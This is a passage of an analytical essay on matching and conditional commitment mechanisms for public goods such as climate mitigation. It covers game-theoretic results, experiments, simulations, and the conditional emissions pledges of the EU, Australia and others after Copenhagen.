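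Dijkstra and Nentjes describe another way to reduce the information that parties need. A coordinator quotes each country an exchange rate, the number of units the whole world will supply for each unit from that country. The country replies with the amount it would supply at that rate, and the coordinator adjusts the quotes until all countries want the same world total. In the game with identical countries, each would respond to a quote of 2 by offering 0.6 and expecting a world total of 1.2. The outcome is the same as under Guttman's scheme, but each country needs to know only its own costs and benefits. A country could still misreport these to get a better quote.

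The standard results also require an interior solution, in which every party would make some flat contribution. Liu shows that a party that would make no flat contribution gives nothing until the matching rate passes a threshold, because below that rate even the reduced price is too high.

Finally, everybody must take part, and most of the firm results concern two countries. For more than two, Boadway and colleagues argue that the rates at which any two countries match each other should multiply to 1. With ten identical countries, each would match each of the others one for one, so a flat unit from one country would bring nine more. However, Molina and colleagues found gaps in the published version of the proof and in 2020 described the case of more than two countries as an open problem. They prove rigorously that two countries, which may differ in their costs and damages, both emit less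 and are better off than with no agreement, and that no small change in mitigation could then benefit both.

### When only one side offers to match

In the two-country game with equal damage, suppose only A can commit to a matching rate, and it chooses 0.5. B responds by raising its mitigation from 0.3 to 0.45, so A owes 0.225 in matching mitigation. A then cuts its flat contribution from 0.3 to 0.075, which leaves its total at 0.3. A's payoff rises from 0.721 to 0.748, but B's falls to 0.714, leaving B worse off than if A had never offered to match.

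Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2006), in *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods*, find the same pattern in a model with different preferences and constant costs. The country that can commit raises its matching rate until its own flat contribution falls to zero. It does better than if both could commit, while the other country does worse than with no matching. They find that a step-shaped offer, which promises a fixed amount in return for a fixed amount, can be efficient even if only one side can commit.

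*Pareto Improvement through Unilateral Matching of Public Good Contributions* (Buchholz, Cornes and colleagues, 2014) suggests that the country offering the match should also commit to keeping its flat contribution unchanged. A would then contribute 0.3 plus 0.225.

| A's offer | A's mitigation | B's mitigation | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 0.300 | 0.450 if matched, otherwise 0.300 | 0.721 | 0.721 |
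| Rate of 0.5, A free to cut its flat contribution | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.748 | 0.714 |
| Rate of 0.5, A keeps its flat contribution at 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.450 | 0.733 | 0.755 |
| The same, but A matches only what B does above 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.746 | 0.728 |

Without any offer, both countries do 0.3. Both protected versions leave each country better off than it would be with no offer. A is only slightly worse off under the last version than under the one that harms B, so a designer could reasonably require the last version.

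B's loss also depends on A's matching rate. A profits most in this game at a rate of about 0.78, where it owes 0.42 and has no flat contribution left to cut. B then gets 0.726, slightly more than with no matching.

### Matching inside a small group

If only some countries join, the outsiders may do less as the members do more. *Potentially Harmful International Cooperation on Global Public Good Provision* (Buchholz, Cornes and Rübbelke, 2012) analyses a group that sets one matching rate for its members while everyone else acts alone. Unusually, the paper allows the rate to be negative, so that members penalise each other's contributions. It suggests that governments could do this by subsidising fossil fuels.

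In an example with seven identical countries, each has an income of 1 and the same kind of payoff as in Liu's example. Without matching, they supply 0.875 of the public good in total, and each gets a payoff of 0.766. A group of three does best by choosing a matching rate so negative that its members give nothing. The four outsiders then give more, but the total supply falls to 0.8. Each member's payoff is 0.8, while each outsider's is only 0.64. If one outsider joined, the group of four would choose full matching instead, and the total supply would rise to 2.

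Buchholz and colleagues find this harm only in groups of two or three, under the preferences they use for their examples. A treaty could also protect outsiders by prohibiting negative rates, but the group of three would then achieve nothing. Its members would choose not to match at all, since full matching would give them only 0.75 each.

### Simulations with twelve world regions

Real regions differ far more than these countries do. Simulations of 2020 to 2100, calibrated to economic and climate estimates for twelve world regions, compare three matching rules. A group counts as stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The last column gives the cut in emissions as a share of what they would be without climate policy.

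| Rule | Stable group | Emissions cut |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | None | 10.2% |
| Agreement without matching | Europe and the "rest of the world" region | 15.1% |
| Members match only each other | None | 10.2% |
| Members match only outsiders | United States and China | 24.2% |
| Members match everybody | All twelve regions | 57.8% |
| Best joint outcome | Not stable | 93.0% |

Matching only fellow members is the worst of the three rules, because a region can leave and still benefit from the others' cuts. When the United States and China match the outsiders, every region gains, with payoffs rising by 65% to 137%. This works like A's one-sided offer at 0.78, since neither country can escape its obligation by making a negative flat contribution.

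Matching everybody at a rate of about 0.42 cuts emissions most, but it leaves China's payoff 49% lower than with no agreement. China stays in only because it would do even worse if it left, since the remaining members would then set high matching rates and cut their flat contributions. A government might well refuse to enter such an agreement. The plan also requires the United States, Europe and China each to remove more greenhouse gas than they would otherwise have emitted.

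In all these simulations, the members set a single rate to maximise their joint payoff, so the results do not test Guttman's version, in which each party chooses its own rate. Molina and colleagues cite a simulation by Kawamata and Horita that is closer to Guttman's version and includes six countries and regions. In that simulation, matching reduced emissions substantially, but Kawamata and Horita did not check whether any region would gain by leaving.

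### Laboratory tests and Varian's compensation mechanism

Guttman tested mutual matching himself in 1986, with groups of three to six people who played a public goods game repeatedly. According to Molina and colleagues, matching increased contributions. That supports the basic idea, but the theory predicts full efficiency, not just an increase, and it concerns a single round.

A related scheme replaces matching contributions with payments. In the compensation mechanism that the economist Hal Varian proposed in 1994, players first offer to pay each other for cooperating and then decide whether to cooperate. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) explain that the mechanism can lead to efficient outcomes in many settings, including Prisoner's Dilemmas with suitable payoffs.

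For example, suppose each country in the original two-country game can choose a mitigation level of only 0.3 or 0.6. B's payoff is 0.027 higher at 0.3 than at 0.6, whatever A does, so B will accept an offer of 0.03 from A to choose 0.6. B's extra 0.3 of mitigation reduces A's damage by 0.054, so A still gains 0.024 after paying. B has the same reason to make an offer to A. If both offer 0.03, both choose 0.6, the payments cancel out, and each gets a payoff of 0.748.

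Bracht, Figuières and Ratto (2004), in *Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment*, compared a compensation mechanism, in which players could subsidise each other's contributions, with a tax-subsidy mechanism, which rewarded players who gave more than the average of the others and penalised those who gave less. Both mechanisms raised contributions, and the average contribution under the tax-subsidy mechanism was close to the theoretical prediction. But a tax-subsidy mechanism needs an authority to collect the penalties, and countries have no such authority. Under the compensation mechanism, the players set the subsidies themselves and need outside help only to ensure that everyone pays what they offered.

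## Writing an offer that states how much for how much

A party that promises to match at a fixed rate must double its contribution if the others double theirs. A party can instead publish a conditional commitment function, a schedule of the least it will do for each level of what the others do, and choose how its commitment varies with theirs. One country might commit to a single increase once the others reach a certain level, while another might raise its commitment steadily up to a ceiling.

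When parties draft their offers separately, many outcomes or none may satisfy all of them. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*, a paper by Jobst Heitzig, avoids this with two rules. First, a party's schedule may never promise less when others contribute more. Second, if several outcomes satisfy all the schedules, the parties must carry out the one with the highest contributions, called the largest feasible profile.

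### Finding the largest feasible profile

Anyone who has the schedules can work out the result:

1. Write down the most that each party offers under any circumstances.
2. Check each party's schedule against the current figures. If its condition fails, lower that party to the most its schedule offers at those figures.
3. Repeat the second step until no figure changes.

Heitzig and colleagues give an example with four countries. Country A passes a law promising to cut 1 gigatonne (a billion tonnes) for every 2 gigatonnes of global cuts, up to 10 a year. B, C and D each pass a law promising 8 if the global total reaches 30. The highest offers are 10, 8, 8 and 8, which add up to 34. Half of 34 is 17, so A stays at its ceiling of 10. The total is above 30, so the other three stay at 8. Nothing needs lowering, and all four laws become binding at once without a treaty. (The example counts tonnes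 of carbon, and the whole world emits only about 10 gigatonnes of carbon a year from fossil fuels, so the figures are purely illustrative.)

Now suppose D repeals its law.

| Step | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest offers | 10 | 8 | 8 | 26 |
| First check | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Second check | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Third check | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The total of 26 is below 30, which releases B and C. A's obligation then halves at every check and falls towards zero. This happens because A's own cuts count towards the global total, so promising half of the total is the same as matching the other countries one for one. Once B and C have dropped out, A has nothing to match.

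The promises need not be amounts. Heitzig reconstructs the package that seven governments agreed, after long preparation, at their 1978 summit in Bonn. In his version, the United States reduces oil imports if France cuts tariffs, France cuts tariffs if Germany stimulates its economy, and Germany does so if Britain cuts tariffs. Britain cuts tariffs if Japan grows faster and shrinks its trade surplus, Japan grows faster if Canada does, and Canada grows faster if the United States acts on oil and inflation. Only the American promise on inflation and the Japanese one on trade are unconditional. If Canada drops out, the procedure removes Japanese growth, then the British tariff cut, and so on round the circle until only the two unconditional promises remain. Heitzig, who already knew what the governments had agreed, needs only eight conditions to produce the deal, whereas the negotiators made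 at least twenty-two separate demands of each other.

### Why the rules give a single answer

Suppose two different outcomes both satisfy every schedule. An outcome that assigns each party the higher of its two figures also satisfies every schedule, because each party then faces others who do at least as much as before, and no schedule promises less when others do more. This combined outcome is at least as high for every party as either of the original two, so there is only one highest outcome. The procedure never goes below that outcome, because it lowers a party's figure only when the schedule rules that figure out.

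Without the first rule, there may be no answer. In an example from *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, one person will go on holiday only if a second person goes, and the second will go only if the first stays at home. The paper treats such a clash as a disagreement and gives everyone the worst payoff in the game. This default is risky because, with four or more players, it allows any outcome to be an equilibrium, however bad. The promises can be arranged so that no player can end the clash alone.

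The second rule, which picks the largest outcome, matters just as much. If two countries each offer "0.6 if you do 0.6", both pledges hold when both do 0.6, but also when neither does anything extra. Heitzig shows that if the rule picked the smallest outcome instead, step-shaped offers would never produce any extra contributions in equilibrium.

His results also assume that each party prefers to do less itself, other things being equal, and is never harmed when others do more. An oil exporter that loses sales when its customers cut emissions violates the second assumption.

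### One step, two steps or a slope

B, C and D could instead have added a fallback to their offers, such as 5 if the total reaches only 20, or promised 30% of the global total up to a ceiling of 8. If all four countries take part, they contribute 10, 8, 8 and 8 under each version, but the versions lead to different contributions if a country leaves.

| Offer by B, C and D | Total with all four | Total without D | Total without C and D | Cuts by others that D loses by leaving |
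|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 if the total reaches 30 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| The same, or 5 if it reaches 20 | 34 | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| 30% of the total, up to 8 | 34 | 25 | 0 | 1 |

With the sloping offer, B and C each drop only from 8 to 7.5 when D leaves. Heitzig and colleagues favour smooth schedules for this reason. If a recession or an unexpected rise in costs forces one country to offer less, the other countries' obligations adjust automatically, and no other parliament has to amend its law.

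The last column shows the drawback. Under the single step, D loses all 26 gigatonnes of the others' cuts if it leaves, so it has a strong reason to stay. Under the slope, it loses only 1 and saves the cost of its own 8. A schedule that penalizes accidental shortfalls lightly therefore also penalizes free riding lightly. The two-step version is a compromise, since it keeps 20 gigatonnes of cuts if D leaves, but D still loses a lot by leaving.

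Even the sloping offers produce nothing if C leaves as well. A offers half of the total and B offers 30%, so the total would have to equal 80% of itself, which is possible only if it is zero. Proportional offers need to add up to at least 100% of the total to produce anything.

Another weakness of the original offers is that they total 34, but B, C and D require a total of only 30. A could lower its ceiling from 10 to 6 and the others would still owe 8 each. B could likewise cut its offer from 8 to 4, but if both did so, the total would fall to 26 and the agreement would collapse. Setting the conditions at 34 would remove the temptation to cut, but then the smallest shortfall by anyone would release everybody.

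### Agreements that no group wants to leave

Many poor deals are Nash equilibria of the pledging game, because a Nash equilibrium requires only that no party can do better by changing its pledge alone. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of parties can make all its members better off by changing their pledges together.

The core is a related idea that applies to contributions instead of pledges. A set of contributions is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by changing its own contributions while everybody outside the group did only what they would do without an agreement. Heitzig's main result is that the strong Nash equilibria in these schedules produce exactly the sets of contributions in the core.

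His example of three competing firms shows why the stricter test matters. The firms' shared good is a high price, and each contributes by producing less. Each earns 0.56 if they all act alone, and their total profit is highest when they cut output by a combined 0.75. Suppose firms 1 and 2 cut 0.35 each and firm 3 cuts only 0.05. Firms 1 and 2 then earn 0.60 each and firm 3 earns 1.05, so no firm gains by withdrawing alone. But if firms 1 and 2 leave together and make their own deal, they earn 0.63 each, even after firm 3 returns to full output. The lopsided deal is therefore a Nash equilibrium outside the core. Customers have reason to object to all of these deals because each raises the price, from 1.75 to 2.50 in the three-firm case.

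The core can be empty, in which case no strong equilibrium exists. Heitzig proves that it is non-empty if costs are separate from benefits and each extra unit of the good is worth at least as much as the last. The linear climate damage in the two-country game meets this condition. Damage that rises faster as emissions grow does not, because early cuts are then worth more than later ones, but the core may still be non-empty.

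The core also need not contain the outcome with the highest joint payoff. In another of Heitzig's examples, three countries differ in their damages and costs, and that outcome requires most from country 1, which has the cheapest cuts and the least to gain. According to the paper, the outcome is outside the core but could still be a plain Nash equilibrium. However, by the paper's own figures, country 1 would get 0, compared with 5.5 if nobody pledged anything, so it would refuse to take part. A schedule can include a payment to country 1, which could solve this problem.

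### How generous to be, and when

A party can also offer more than a single step by publishing a schedule of every combination of contributions that would leave it just as well off as some target outcome. Heitzig proves that the parties reach the core after a single round if they start with no offers and take turns publishing such schedules, each using as its target the outcome it likes best among those the earlier schedules allow.

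In the two-country game, A would begin by offering to accept any combination that leaves it with at least 0.721, its payoff with no pledges. B would then choose the combination it likes best, in which A does 0.68 and B does 0.54. This is efficient, but A's payoff is still 0.721 while B's is 0.772. Because A's offer was so broad, B gets the entire gain. A narrower offer of "0.6 if you do 0.6" would have given A a payoff of 0.748.

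Going first can also be an advantage. Heitzig states, without giving the proof, that if each party chooses its schedule once, in a known order, and looks ahead, the result is that of the previous case with the order reversed. A would then offer 0.54 on condition that B does 0.68, and B could do no better than accept. Heitzig and colleagues likewise expect countries that legislate quickly to gain some control over the agenda. Countries that already cut emissions unconditionally are at a disadvantage, because they have less left to offer.

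Heitzig also simulated three countries that started with no offers and amended their laws over 30 years. Each year, one country chose a new schedule between the narrow and generous kinds. Nearly all of the 100 runs ended close to the core. He proved that such a process can settle only in the core, but not that it always settles.

When parties revise their offers, they should add the new offer before withdrawing the old one. Suppose countries A and B have both pledged "0.4 if you do 0.4" and A would like to move to 0.6. If A replaces its pledge with "0.6 if you do 0.6", neither pledge's condition is met, and both countries fall back to 0.3. If A keeps the old offer alongside the new one, both stay at 0.4 until B is ready to move. Oechssler builds this into his version by having every player submit two statements, one to protect the current level and one to propose something better.

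### Laboratory tests

*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) studies the simplest version, in which each person either contributes or does not. Each person's offer is "I will contribute if at least this many people do."

*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) describes an experiment in Heidelberg with 195 people, who played in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, a player had 10 points and could either keep them or invest them all in a project that gave 6 points to every member of the group. An investor therefore lost 4 points, while the group as a whole gained 20.

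Some groups chose whether to invest. In the others, each player chose from 0 to 5 how many other players would have to invest for them to invest too. There were only four other players, so choosing 5 meant refusing. A computer then found the largest number of investors that met every investor's condition. For example, if three players choose 2, one chooses 4 and one chooses 5, the player who chose 4 drops out because only three others are willing, and the remaining three invest.

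In half of the conditions, everybody benefited from the project and knew it. In the other half, each player had a 20% chance of getting nothing from it, and players knew only whether they themselves would benefit. The table shows the percentage of players who invested in the last ten rounds, excluding those who could not benefit.

| Setting | Plain choice | Conditional offers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits | 60 | 93 |
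| Some may not benefit | 53 | 81 |

Contributions were similar under the two methods in the early rounds. Plain giving then declined, as it usually does, while conditional giving did not. When everybody benefited, conditional giving rose, and in the last four rounds every group using conditional offers had at least four investors.

Reischmann counts investment by four of the five players as efficient, because nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. But this can leave a free rider. If four players each pledge to invest only if at least three others do, they all invest and get 24 points each, while the fifth player refuses and gets 34. Full investment would give everyone 30. Any of the four could require four others instead, but if only one does so, nobody invests that round. The slack in A's agreement with B, C and D causes the same problem.

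When some players might not benefit, contributions under conditional offers fell sharply at the end, more than they did under plain giving. Some players tried to free ride on a working arrangement, and their withdrawal released everyone else from their offers. The advantage of conditional offers in this setting was only weakly significant over all 20 rounds (p = 0.06) but clear over the last ten.

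The theory behind the mechanism assumes that players make only offers that cost them nothing immediately and could not leave them contributing in a worse outcome than the present one. Only 41% of offers met both conditions in the setting where everyone benefited, and 53% did in the other setting. Yet Reischmann and Oechssler report that 14 of the 20 groups using conditional offers settled on a stable outcome, and that all 14 outcomes were efficient, as the theory predicts. Of the 19 groups using plain giving, 8 settled, and only 4 of those did so efficiently. The mechanism evidently works even when many players take risks that the theory rules out.

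Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022), in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, extended the idea to contributions of varying size. Each player sent two offers to contribute a certain amount if the group's total reached a certain level. When players had complete information, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient, and contributions were significantly higher than under plain giving. With incomplete information, contributions stayed fairly high and did not decline over time. An efficient outcome is harder to reach with varying amounts than in the simpler game, because players have to agree on how much to contribute as well as on who takes part.

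According to Oechssler, a later experiment by Casari and colleagues found that the mechanism also works in groups of 15. In *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods*, Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues (2022) found that conditional commitments made through a mediator also increase contributions, but described the evidence on such commitments as scarce. Computers or mediators enforced the promises in these experiments, so the studies show how people write and revise offers they cannot break.

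### Learning agents in a climate model

Heitzig and colleagues also tried the schedules in RICE-N, a simulation of the world's economy and climate in which a learning agent controls each region. In every five-year period, each region submitted a few offers, each paired with a condition. An offer could cover emissions cuts, consumption and lower tariffs on clean imports. The conditions referred to global averages, which are simpler to learn than separate conditions for every other region. The program then found the largest feasible profile, and each region had to respect the resulting limits when it set its policies.

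The team called the results "promising but mixed and somewhat inconclusive" and decided not to use them as evidence. The same learning method had also achieved only half of the possible gain in the two-country game, where the answer was known, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the schedules.

One likely cause is that a better offer brings no reward until the other agents have learned to accept it. By then, the first agent may have stopped making it. The method also made each agent treat the others as a fixed part of its surroundings, although they were all changing at the same time.

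The agents also sometimes agreed to cut too much. Suppose A and B both have standing offers of "0.6 if you do 0.6" and "0.9 if you do 0.9". The rule selects 0.9 for each, and each gets 0.721, the same as with no pledges. To return to 0.6, one of them has to delete its higher offer and keep the lower one. An agent that never made the lower offer, or deleted it earlier, drops back to 0.3 instead.

The team tried letting agents rank their offers, so that the program no longer had to choose the largest outcome. This helped somewhat with few players but failed with many, because a single bad ranking could still push the result too high. They therefore added a simple vote over the outcomes. They also tried rewarding the agents for the group's success early in training and then phasing this out, but this did not improve results significantly.

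### Passing an offer as law

A parliament could enact a schedule and bind its country to the largest feasible profile produced by its own law and similar laws abroad. It could add offers on other subjects later. In the example of Heitzig and colleagues, country B amends its law to offer $10 billion for a global compensation fund if a fifth country cuts certain tariffs to 10%. The offers still need compatible units, so countries that legislate later have good reason to copy the measures the first country used.

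Heitzig and colleagues expect conditional laws to be easier to promote at home than unconditional ones. They also argue that one country's matching offer helps campaigners elsewhere, who can say that any cut by their own government will bring further cuts abroad. But *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, by Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, reports three experiments in ten large emitting countries in which only unconditional pledges increased public support for ambitious policy in other countries. Another government may still respond to the larger payoff from its own cuts, but the country making the offer should not count on foreign voters to press for a matching law.

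The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, which inspired Heitzig's schedules, shows how separate laws can refer to each other. Each member state passes the same law, promising to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. The promise takes effect only when the members together hold at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes, enough to decide a presidential election. A state can withdraw, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a presidential term takes effect only after the next president has qualified. This prevents a state from leaving once it has seen the election result.

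Maine joined in April 2024, bringing the compact to 17 states and the District of Columbia, with 209 electoral votes. That was 61 short of the 270 required, so the compact had no effect on the election that November. In the procedure, each member starts at its promised action, the total fails the condition, and each member drops to zero. Legal scholars disagree about whether the compact needs the consent of Congress.

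All of the members at that point had voted for the Democratic candidate in 2020. The condition protects a state from changing its system alone, but it gives a state that prefers the present system no reason to join. Such a state may also be worse off when others join, which violates the assumption that nobody is harmed when others do more. The compact's condition is easier to check than a climate law's would be, because anyone can add up electoral votes, whereas a country that promises to cut 8 gigatonnes if the world cuts 30 needs somebody to measure the 30.

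## Deciding who judges whether the condition has been met

In March 2007 the leaders of the European Union's member states promised that by 2020 the EU would emit at least 20% less greenhouse gas than in 1990, whatever other countries did. They also offered to raise the cut to 30%, "provided that other developed countries commit themselves to comparable emission reductions" and that the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately" (European Council, *Presidency Conclusions*, 2007). The leaders did not define "comparable" or "adequately", and they named nobody to decide whether other countries had met the condition.

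The offer was an unconditional contribution of 20%, plus a single conditional step of ten percentage points. Stavros Dimas, then the EU's environment commissioner, hoped the unconditional part would also persuade others. In Agence Europe's *Spring summit may choose to make targets on renewables binding*, he says the EU would set an example "to convince the United States and other partners".

### Four measures of a comparable effort

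Nearly two years later, officials were still working out what "comparable" could mean. The European Commission's *Towards a comprehensive climate change agreement in Copenhagen* (2009) starts from a total cut for developed countries of 30% below 1990 levels, or about 27% below 2005 levels. The Commission's staff divided this total among the countries in four ways.

Each way rests on a plausible idea of fairness. Richer countries can afford to do more. Countries that emit a lot per unit of output probably have more cheap cuts left to make. Countries whose emissions have risen since 1990 have done less so far, and those with fast-growing populations find the same cut harder. The table shows the cut each idea would require by 2020, as a percentage of 2005 emissions.

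| Country or group | Income per person | Emissions per unit of output | Emissions trend since 1990 | Population growth | Mix of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 25.1 | 20.1 | 22.4 | 38.1 | 24 |
| United States | 45.3 | 26.8 | 41.5 | 13.1 | 34 |
| Japan | 37.1 | 6.1 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 29 |
| Canada | 36.5 | 32.5 | 46.8 | 14.4 | 39 |
| Russia and other former Soviet states | rise of 15.5 | 46.0 | rise of 6.0 | 42.7 | 12 |

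A "comparable" American cut could therefore be anything from 13% to 45%. In the Commission's economic model, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would each lose least if cuts were based on population growth, while the EU and Japan would each lose least if they were based on emissions per unit of output.

The staff also considered making the cuts wherever they were cheapest. They rejected this because Russia, which is relatively poor and has many cheap cuts available, would have paid about two and a half times the global average as a share of its income. They thought a mix of the four indicators was most likely to be accepted, and worked out an example in which they chose how much each indicator could add to a country's target. In this example, the EU's target was 24% below 2005 levels, almost exactly what its 30% offer already amounted to, while the United States would have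 had to cut 34%.

### Why Europe stayed at 20%

The Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009 ended without a binding treaty. Governments agreed instead that each country would submit its own pledge by the end of January 2010. The United States offered to cut its emissions to 17% below 2005 levels, subject to a climate law that Congress never passed.

In a draft of the European Commission's *Unlocking Europe's potential in clean innovation and growth* (2010), officials judged that the American pledge fell short of what the EU had expected. The United States was richer than the EU, had done less so far and emitted more per unit of output, which covers three of the four indicators. On the fourth, population growth, the 17% pledged was more than the 13.1% required, so an American negotiator could have replied that the pledge was comparable.

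The total was harder to dispute. The developed countries' pledges added up to a cut of 12% to 18% from 1990 levels, while the EU had proposed 30% for the group. Choosing a different indicator could not have closed that gap, because the indicators only divide the total among countries.

In March 2010, the EU's leaders kept the offer open, saying that the EU was "committed to take a decision" to move to 30% if others met the same conditions, according to a memo from the European Commission (2010). Meeting the conditions would therefore have led to another round of bargaining among 27 governments rather than directly to a lower emissions limit. The EU never took the decision, and its 2020 target remained 20%.

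### Australia's more detailed conditions

Australia offered to cut its emissions to 5% below their 2000 level by 2020 without conditions, and to 15% or 25% below if other countries did enough. Its government wrote much more detailed conditions than the EU had. The Climate Change Authority's *Targets and Progress Review Final Report* (2014) lists them in full. The Authority, an independent body that advises the Australian government, assessed each condition in *Appendix B Global action to reduce greenhouse gas emissions*. Concentrations in the table are in parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other greenhouse gases.

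| Target | Main conditions | The Authority's finding |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | Not needed |
| Above 5% | Clear targets from the major emitters, good reason to believe them, and clear accounting rules | All three met |
| 15% | Advanced economies cut 15–25% below 1990 in total; the world is on track for 510–540 ppm; large developing economies take verifiable action; forests and carbon markets make progress | Two met, two partially met |
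| 25% | Advanced economies cut at least 25% below 1990; large developing economies cut at least 20% below their expected emissions; the world is on track for 450 ppm, with five sets of conditions in all | One partially met, four not met |

People could disagree even about whether the numerical conditions had been met. Estimates of what the advanced economies had pledged ranged from 12% to 18%, on either side of the 15% minimum. Most studies estimated that the world was on track for about 550 ppm, but the uncertainty was so large that the Authority could not rule out 540. It accepted that readers "legitimately might come to different conclusions" about the 15% target.

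Several industry groups, including the Business Council of Australia, argued that the conditions for going above 5% were also unmet, mainly because the large developing economies had not committed to restrain their emissions substantially. The Authority disputed this and added that such a commitment was a condition for 15%, not for going above 5%.

Australia also had a problem with the word "comparable". Its 15% target was a bigger cut since 2005 than the American or Canadian pledge, but it would have left Australians with the highest emissions per person of all the countries the Authority compared. The choice of base year mattered as well. In the UN climate convention's *A compilation of questions to Australia* (2015), China pointed out that Australia's 25% cut from 2000 was only an 11% cut from 1990, or 20% if land use and forests count. Yet Australia would make that cut only if advanced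 economies cut at least 25% from 1990. China asked how that was fair and how Australia defined "international action".

### What the government did with the advice

The Authority recommended a 15% cut plus an allowance Australia had left over from the first period of the Kyoto Protocol, when it emitted less than its limit. Together these came to 19%, according to *Australia should cut emissions by 19 per cent to play fair role* (Arup, 2014). This would have let Australia emit 4,193 million tons between 2013 and 2020, compared with 4,619 million under the 5% target.

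The Authority had found the case for 15% unclear, so its recommendation did not follow from the conditions alone. The law also required it to weigh climate science, fairness and cost, and the Authority described the conditions as only one input to its advice. A foreign government could not have predicted the recommendation from the published conditions.

The government did not have to accept it either. Tony Abbott's new government had already introduced a bill to abolish the Climate Change Authority, according to AFP's *Climate body says Australia emissions target 'not credible'* (2014). The Authority's *Targets and Progress Review Final Report* notes that Australia had committed to say by 30 April 2014 whether it would raise its target. The Australian Government's *Submission to the Ad-Hoc Working Group on the Durban Platform* (May 2014) says the government was "firmly committed" to 5%.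 Australia's environment ambassador reported on the same target to the UNFCCC (2015) a year later.

Strictly speaking, the government had not broken its word. Its policy was not to go above 5% *until* the first set of conditions was satisfied. Other countries could tell from this when a larger cut might become possible, but the government had not promised one. The European wording after Copenhagen had a similar gap.

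The Climate Change Authority outlasted the bill, and its *2035 Targets Advice report released* (2025) recommended an emissions cut of 62–70% below 2005 levels by 2035. Its *2025 Annual Progress Report* (2025) confirms that Australia has committed to that range. Independent advice can matter, but in both cases the outcome depended on whether the government of the day agreed with it.

### Other pledges after Copenhagen

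Norway pledged to cut emissions to 30% below 1990 levels, and to 40% below if the major emitters agreed on cuts in line with limiting warming to 2°C. Whether that condition is met depends on how one divides the remaining emissions among countries and decades. Japan made its whole pledge of a 25% cut conditional on a "fair and effective" agreement that included all major economies, and gave no lower figure in case there was none. After the nuclear disaster of 2011, Japan replaced the pledge with a target of 3.8% below 2005 levels, about 3% *above* 1990 levels.

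Canada promised to cut its emissions to 17% below 2005 levels and said it would align this target with whatever target the United States enacted. Anyone could have checked whether that condition was met, but it was weak because it made Canada's policy depend on a vote in the American Congress.

Russia offered to keep its emissions 15–25% below their 1990 level, with the figure depending partly on how other countries agreed to count its forests. Its emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy, so even a target 25% below 1990 would have allowed a rise of 17.5% from 2005. The European Commission thought Russia might have emitted no more than this even without any climate policy. If so, a country that insisted on matching Russia's percentage would have made an effort in return for none from Russia.

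These pledges also depended on each other. The previous section's procedure for finding the largest feasible profile shows what could follow. It starts with every developed country at its highest pledge, for a total cut of 18%. If the EU's test is the 30% it had proposed for the group, and Australia looks only at the advanced economies' total, the EU falls back to 20% and Australia drops from 25% to 15%. By the Commission's figures, this lowers the total to about 14.6%, which is below the minimum for Australia's 15% target, so Australia ends at 5%.

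### What a usable trigger needs

The EU could have written something more like this:

*If developed countries have laws in force on 31 December 2011 that commit them to a total cut of at least 25% below 1990 by 2020, leaving out forests and leftover Kyoto allowances, the EU's legal limit on emissions falls to the 30% path on 1 January 2013. The secretariat of the UN climate convention does the calculation.*

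This version has a measurable quantity, a date, a named judge and an automatic consequence. The condition would still not have been met, because the pledges came to 18% at most and few of them were law. But everyone would have known that developed countries were about 1.3 billion tons a year short. A government considering a larger pledge could also have calculated how much closer that pledge would bring the others to the European cut, which was impossible when the condition said only "comparable".

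The designer has to choose what to measure. Pledges are available early, but a government can announce one without acting on it. Emissions are better evidence, but the final figures for 2020 arrive after 2020, when it is too late for anyone else to respond. Laws are a reasonable compromise. In 2010, the EU was the only large developed emitter that had written its pledge for 2020 into law, so its own unconditional contribution would have passed the test it set for others.

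The condition should also specify the accounting rules. Under the Kyoto Protocol, countries that emitted less than their limit could save their unused allowances for later. The European Commission estimated that these allowances could reduce a 30% cut for developed countries to a real cut of 26% or less. A uniform carbon price would avoid arguments over which percentage cuts are comparable, but someone would still have to measure the price.

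The party that would have to do more if the condition were met should not be the judge. Australia came closest to separating the two roles, with an independent body and a deadline, but it left the decision with the government. To separate them fully, a parliament would have to pass the larger cut in advance and have it take effect when the judge finds that the condition has been met. The Authority's experience suggests that the judge also needs some protection, such as a fixed term or a base outside the country, since a government can propose to abolish an adviser whose findings it dislikes.

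One argument for leaving governments some discretion is that a country can meet a purely numerical test without real effort. Russia's pledge shows that a large percentage cut may require no effort, yet an automatic rule would have counted the pledge in full. Counting only extra cuts, as in some matching schemes, would bring back disputes over what each country would have done anyway. A better safeguard may be a short period in which a party can object on grounds listed beforehand, after which the larger cut takes effect unless the judge upholds the objection.

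### Whether a conditional offer persuades anyone

Writing precise conditions is worthwhile only if the offer can change what other countries do. *Australian Climate Change Authority (CCA)*, an opinion article from Shaping Tomorrow's World, argues that Australia should drop all its conditions. Its author expects poor countries to be unimpressed when one of the world's highest emitters per person waits for them to act, and says a justified target is justified whatever others do.

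On the other side, Aklin and colleagues cite Underdal and co-authors (2012) and Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018) for the view that conditional pledges can raise ambition worldwide. The two-country game illustrates the basic argument. Suppose A offers to do 0.1 more than its selfish rate of 0.3, which would save B 0.018 in damage. If A asks B to do 0.2 more in return, B loses 0.012 on its own mitigation and should accept. If A asks for 0.3 more, B loses 0.027 and should refuse. A conditional offer can therefore secure more mitigation than it promises, as long as it does not ask for too much.

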